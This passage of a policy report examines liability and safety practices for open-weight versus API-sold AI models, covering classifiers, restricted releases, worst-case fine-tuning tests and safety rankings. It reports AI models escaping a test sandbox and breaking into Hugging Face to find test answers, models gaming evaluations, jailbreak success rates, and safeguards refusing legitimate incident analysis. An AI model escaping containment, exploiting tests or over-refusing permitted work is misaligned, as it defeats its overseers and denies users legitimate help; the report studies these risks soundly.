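If the attacker used the API, the police and the victims can start with the developer, which has an account record and perhaps a log of the requests. The clinic could argue that the developer ignored obvious signs of an attack, and the patient could bring a product liability claim. Either might lose, since criminal misuse doesn't necessarily make a model defective and good safeguards sometimes fail. But they would have a company to sue that can probably pay damages.

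The extortionist is just as guilty when using the modified copy, but the evidence is with a host that may keep no logs. The host is the most promising defendant because it chose to sell a model without safeguards and could see the traffic. If the host has no assets or representative in Europe, a judgment against it may be worth little.

The original developer may not know its model was involved. If it finds out, it may have to report the incident to the AI Office, which could ask whether the developer had considered how easily people could remove the safeguards. The patient could argue that such fragile safeguards were a defect from the start. The developer would answer that the version it released refused these requests, and that the hobbyist created the danger. No court has settled which of them is right.

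Nobody is clearly responsible in law for removing the safeguards. The developer didn't remove them, the hobbyist probably falls outside both EU laws, and the host can argue that it only ran a file somebody else had made.

Moving the clinic to California wouldn't help much, because the attack is far too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53. The clinic and the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

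### How the rules affect the decision to publish

None of these laws bans publishing weights, and none requires it, so they don't create the openness trap that Xu and colleagues describe. They mainly affect the expected liability in the inequality from the economic models. For now, they probably make that liability smaller for a developer that publishes weights than for one that sells access, because the publisher can blame whoever changed or ran the model, while the API seller did everything itself.

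This gives companies a legal reason to publish, but it seems a weak one. The API seller in the earlier example would have lost $400 million a year in revenue by publishing, so avoiding all of its $50 million expected liability wouldn't change its decision. The uncertainty may matter more for a company with large assets, since a first ruling against a publisher could be very expensive. A startup with little money has less to fear because it can't pay more than it has.

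The main argument for placing more duty on the original developer is that it is often the only party able to prevent harm. It knows how it trained the model, can afford to test it, and decides whether to release weights that nobody can take back. A hobbyist with a rented chip lacks that knowledge, money and control. The current rules also let a developer benefit from publishing a model while strangers bear much of the risk.

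The argument against full liability is that the developer also collects only a small part of the benefits. In the earlier example, the advertiser gained $260 million a year from publishing before any liability. If the law made it pay for all $400 million of expected harm, it would keep the weights private. Society would lose if the published model was worth more than $140 million a year to everybody else. A developer also can't control what strangers do, so making it fully responsible for their changes might amount to a ban on publishing strong models.

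Mishcon de Reya adds that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced the models' safeguards for a test and took about ten days to identify the problem. The firm thinks a duty to test models above a certain capability would be easier to justify in law than a rule about openness. This is close to Amodei's proposal, but the firm warns that AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

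Liability is a poor substitute for testing because a victim normally has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's act. If five equally capable models are already free, the developer of a sixth can argue that the attacker would have used another. The first developer to publish a model with a new level of capability can't argue this. Liability would therefore fall mostly on whoever publishes first, and add to the commercial reasons for publishing only models that others have already matched.

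Governments could also give hosts more duties, such as checking who their large customers are, keeping records of suspicious use and refusing to sell models stripped of their safeguards. Unlike the original developer, hosts can see the requests. Such duties would cost less than making developers responsible for every copy, and would leave developers free to publish. They wouldn't stop attackers who run the model on their own machines, though running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes at least eight expensive chips.

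## What developers do about safety before and after release

The law leaves developers a lot of freedom in how they prevent misuse. A company that sells access can keep adding protections after release because every request passes through its machines, but one that publishes weights has to do almost all of its safety work before publishing them.

### What an API seller can do

If a customer asks a closed model for help breaking into a server, the model should refuse, because its developer trained it to. If it doesn't, a classifier may block the exchange. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Other software looks for patterns across an account's requests, since an attacker may ask for one harmless-looking step at a time. The company can then close the account, warn the target and retrain the classifier to catch the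 same method.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations and had succeeded with a few. The group pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the victims. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had shut down more than 40 networks for breaking its rules.

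Figures like these include only the misuse that a company noticed. They also make closed models look more dangerous than open-weight ones, because nobody can count the attacks that people carry out with downloaded weights.

Classifiers also block legitimate users. Suppose 100 of every million requests about computer security come from attackers, and a classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests along with the 95 dangerous ones. A stricter classifier would catch more attackers, but it would also block more harmless requests and annoy more customers.

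Some developers check who their customers are before giving them fuller access. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked organizations for government identification before they can use some of its most advanced models through the API. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work and then face fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). These checks are good for business as well as safety, because the company can sell abilities it would otherwise have to block for everyone.

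A developer that publishes the weights gives up all these controls. A hosting provider can set up its own classifiers for a downloaded model, but the developer can't make it do so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A seller can also keep a finished model away from most of its customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security holes. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine.

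Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair security holes before attackers had similar tools. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic did not plan to release this model generally, but hoped to sell equally strong ones after developing better safeguards and trying them first on a less dangerous model.

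Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. It had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Fable 5 came with safety classifiers and cost $10 and $50 per million tokens. Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5, a version without those classifiers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

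Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for about two-thirds of the second quarter. Its accounts imply that revenue still rose from about $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second. Anthropic might have earned more by selling the model to everyone, but restricting it didn't endanger the business.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. The model was probably expensive to run, given its high price, and Anthropic was short of computing power by the summer. A few dozen approved partners are less likely than the general public to distil a model. The restriction also brought Anthropic a lot of attention. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, argues that the company "played the media like a fiddle" and then "tacked some guardrails on" so that it could sell the model. He compares the episode to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019.

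Anthropic doesn't seem to have invented the danger, though, since the maintainers of OpenBSD and other software confirmed it by repairing the holes. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote on the day of the announcement that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, sounded necessary to him. Anthropic had also said in April that it wanted to release a safeguarded model later.

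The safeguards may not have been ready after nine weeks. The government forced Fable 5 off the market days after its release because of reports that someone had bypassed them, though Anthropic considered the problem less serious than the government did. Given the timing, a coming share sale may have made Anthropic more willing to call the safeguards good enough. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the company's releases are understandable on economic grounds and that only its justifications for them are unusual.

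### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several delays. The delay that mattered most to customers was to new models. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse classifiers improved. Johnson (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, along with another about limiting how Anthropic's own staff use a model.

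Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

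He has a point about the cost. Open-weight models are about three months behind, so a six-week delay could use up nearly half the time before a free model matches a new one. But Anthropic kept selling Claude Fable 5.2, which still led Raschka's comparison. A company with the best model loses less by waiting than one whose customers are leaving for a better one.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delays. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that the delays weren't a financial disaster.

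Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation. On the day of its market debut, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that the company had since moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

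In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. He also says that responsible practices help the company recruit staff and sometimes attract customers. If caution has these benefits, it is hard to treat each delay as a pure sacrifice.

The two episodes count against the simplest version of the revenue explanation, in which a company that makes its money by selling access sells every model as soon as it can. In both, Anthropic showed restraint for weeks or months, while it was growing fast and had other strong models to sell. Nobody has yet seen what it would do if a competitor were ahead and its revenue were falling. The removal of Fable 5 in June doesn't help answer that, because the government imposed it.

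The reason for the pause also applies only to closed models. Waiting for better classifiers makes sense if every request will pass through them. If Anthropic were about to publish the weights, even a perfect classifier would not be a reason to go ahead, because users could run the model without it.

### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes weights should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so before release it needs to know how much the model could help a person who has trained it for harmful work.

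*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing harmful requests, then to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser to help, and in hacking contests. It compared the results with those of o3, a closed model it was already selling, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

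The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High", the capability level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. It did a little better than the other open-weight models on some biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not add much to what people could already download. Outside experts reviewed the method.

This is a much harder test than checking whether a model refuses. OpenAI is better at training models than almost any criminal, so a real attacker in 2025 would probably have got less capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Attackers might get more by 2030, because the weights will still be available and training methods will have improved.

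Comparing a model only with those already published can also let small increases in risk add up. If each release makes the best free model 3% more useful to attackers, no single release looks important, but after ten of them the best free model is 34% more useful than at the start. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison. OpenAI's High level was such a limit, and gpt-oss stayed below it.

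Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, also had fixed limits. Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic attack, and would not release one that gave significant help with such an attack until it had reduced the risk. In October 2026, Meta tested Muse Spark Open under its newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta says that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release.

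The announcement says the results show "strong safeguards" and leaves the details to the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights. Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon", so it released weights it can't take back before publishing its complete case for releasing them. Outsiders also need to know what Muse Spark Open can do after someone has trained the safeguards away, which matters more than how strong the safeguards are, but the announcement gives no figures for that.

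Chinese developers have published less about dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers, and compared its results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models. Moonshot also reported cutting hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before release. This can be more effective than training a model to refuse, because a user has to teach the model the missing skill instead of just removing its refusals.

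In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of free classifiers that other companies can run alongside a model. Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on the Qwen3 models has no section on safety testing.

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. It rated R1 alone about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer when combined with a "risk control system" that screens conversations. DeepSeek runs that system on its own service and encouraged other companies to build similar ones, but R1 is less safe on services that don't have one.

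Testing before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability. This matters most for a developer that releases its model's weights, because it can't correct the mistake later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI Frontiers commentary supporting open weights accepts that developers of closed models can monitor use and suspend accounts, and that open models are easier to misuse. But it argues that safety shouldn't rest on the developer alone. Banks can block suspicious payments, and laboratory suppliers can check who is buying their materials. Outsiders can also search published weights for hidden faults, and run a model without giving their data to its developer.

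In July 2026, a security incident occurred while OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype could hack. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect its public service (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, only a tool for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the solutions to the test.

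Hugging Face detected the intruder and removed it without knowing whose it was. It then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the log to closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

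So Hugging Face ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in the log stayed on the company's systems. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," said Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Nvidia soon launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 25 other members, to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios.

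Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A verified account, which OpenAI later gave Hugging Face, might have prevented the refusals. But it would not have solved the privacy problem, and a company under attack may not have time to apply for one.

The case gives less support for publishing the very best models. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Forlini, while the attacking models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an even stronger one. Hugging Face managed with the weaker model because reading a log is easier than breaking into a network. As an AI company, it also had the machines and staff to run such a model, which a small hospital wouldn't have.

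The attackers' actions also show a risk of open weights. The models involved were strong, had reduced refusals, and ran without classifiers monitoring them. Anyone who downloads a model can create the same conditions. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype afterwards, but a developer can't do that to copies other people have downloaded.

But OpenAI had been slow to understand what was happening. The attack began on 9 July. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own systems, but the company did not connect it with the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 16 July, it had asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. API safeguards are meant to control customers, and they don't restrict a company's own experiments if the company switches them off.

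### What independent testers found

Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so outside comparisons are useful. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions meant to divert them from their task.

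The American models in the study included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, so publishing weights doesn't seem to force a developer to accept such poor results. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so its tests left out any screening on DeepSeek's service. CAISI is also part of a government that was competing with China over AI, though a gap this large is still hard to dismiss.

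Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. This is real progress for closed models, but it matters less for models with published weights, because an attacker can retrain them instead of tricking them.

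The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators covering areas such as testing, safety frameworks and governance. The scores work like American school grades, in which an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Score | Country | Main income | Weights of best model public at the time? |
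|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | US | Usage fees and subscriptions | No |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | US | Subscriptions and API fees | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | US and UK | Advertising (Google) | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | US | Advertising and subscriptions | No |
| Zhipu | 1.12 | China | On-premises deployment | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | US | Advertising | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | China | Unknown | Yes |
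| Alibaba | 0.98 | China | Online commerce | No |

Small differences in this table mean little. In the July 2025 edition, five months earlier, Zhipu scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37, and neither company's business has changed as much as its score since then. The index also gives credit for publishing policies, so a company that does careful work but says nothing about it will score badly.

### Income, country, size or capability?

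The two companies that depend most on selling access came first and second, which is evidence against the idea that access revenue makes developers careless. Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising, but Google came close behind the top two, while Meta scored about half as much as Google. xAI and Alibaba keep their best weights private but did not score well.

Nationality doesn't explain the scores any better. All three Chinese companies scored poorly, but so did Meta and xAI. Size hardly matters, since Meta and Alibaba both scored far below Anthropic, which had much less revenue.

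Capability fits the pattern somewhat better. The top three companies also had some of the strongest models in 2025, and a company has more reason to test its models for weapons knowledge when they might have it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. A developer of a weaker model might reasonably do less. That justification doesn't apply to xAI, whose Grok 4 was close to the best models when it came out, and it applies less to the Chinese developers as they catch up.

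Eight companies are too few to separate these influences properly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had strong models, closed weights, plenty of money and founders who had worried about advanced AI for years. Any of these could explain their scores, and so could the attention they get from governments and journalists.

Comparing releases from the same company avoids some of this problem, since the company's nationality, wealth and leadership stay the same. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss for harmful purposes, to test how dangerous others could make the model, because it was going to publish the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for the same reason, while DeepSeek's own service has a screening system that isn't included in the download. The form of release therefore affects which safety work a developer does, whatever its general attitude to safety.

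Income probably affects how long developers keep working on a model's safety after release. A developer that sells API access can use the revenue to pay people to monitor it, and has a reason to keep doing so because a scandal could drive customers away. A developer that releases weights earns nothing from most copies of its model and can't see how people use them, so even a very conscientious one could do less after release.

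Publishers' care before release is harder to compare, because they run different tests and report them in different detail. An institute such as CAISI could partly settle this by giving Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo the same harmful training that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. A developer's nationality would look more important than it does now if the American models turned out much less useful to an attacker than an equally capable Chinese one, and less important if Ergo and Muse Spark Open differed just as much from each other.
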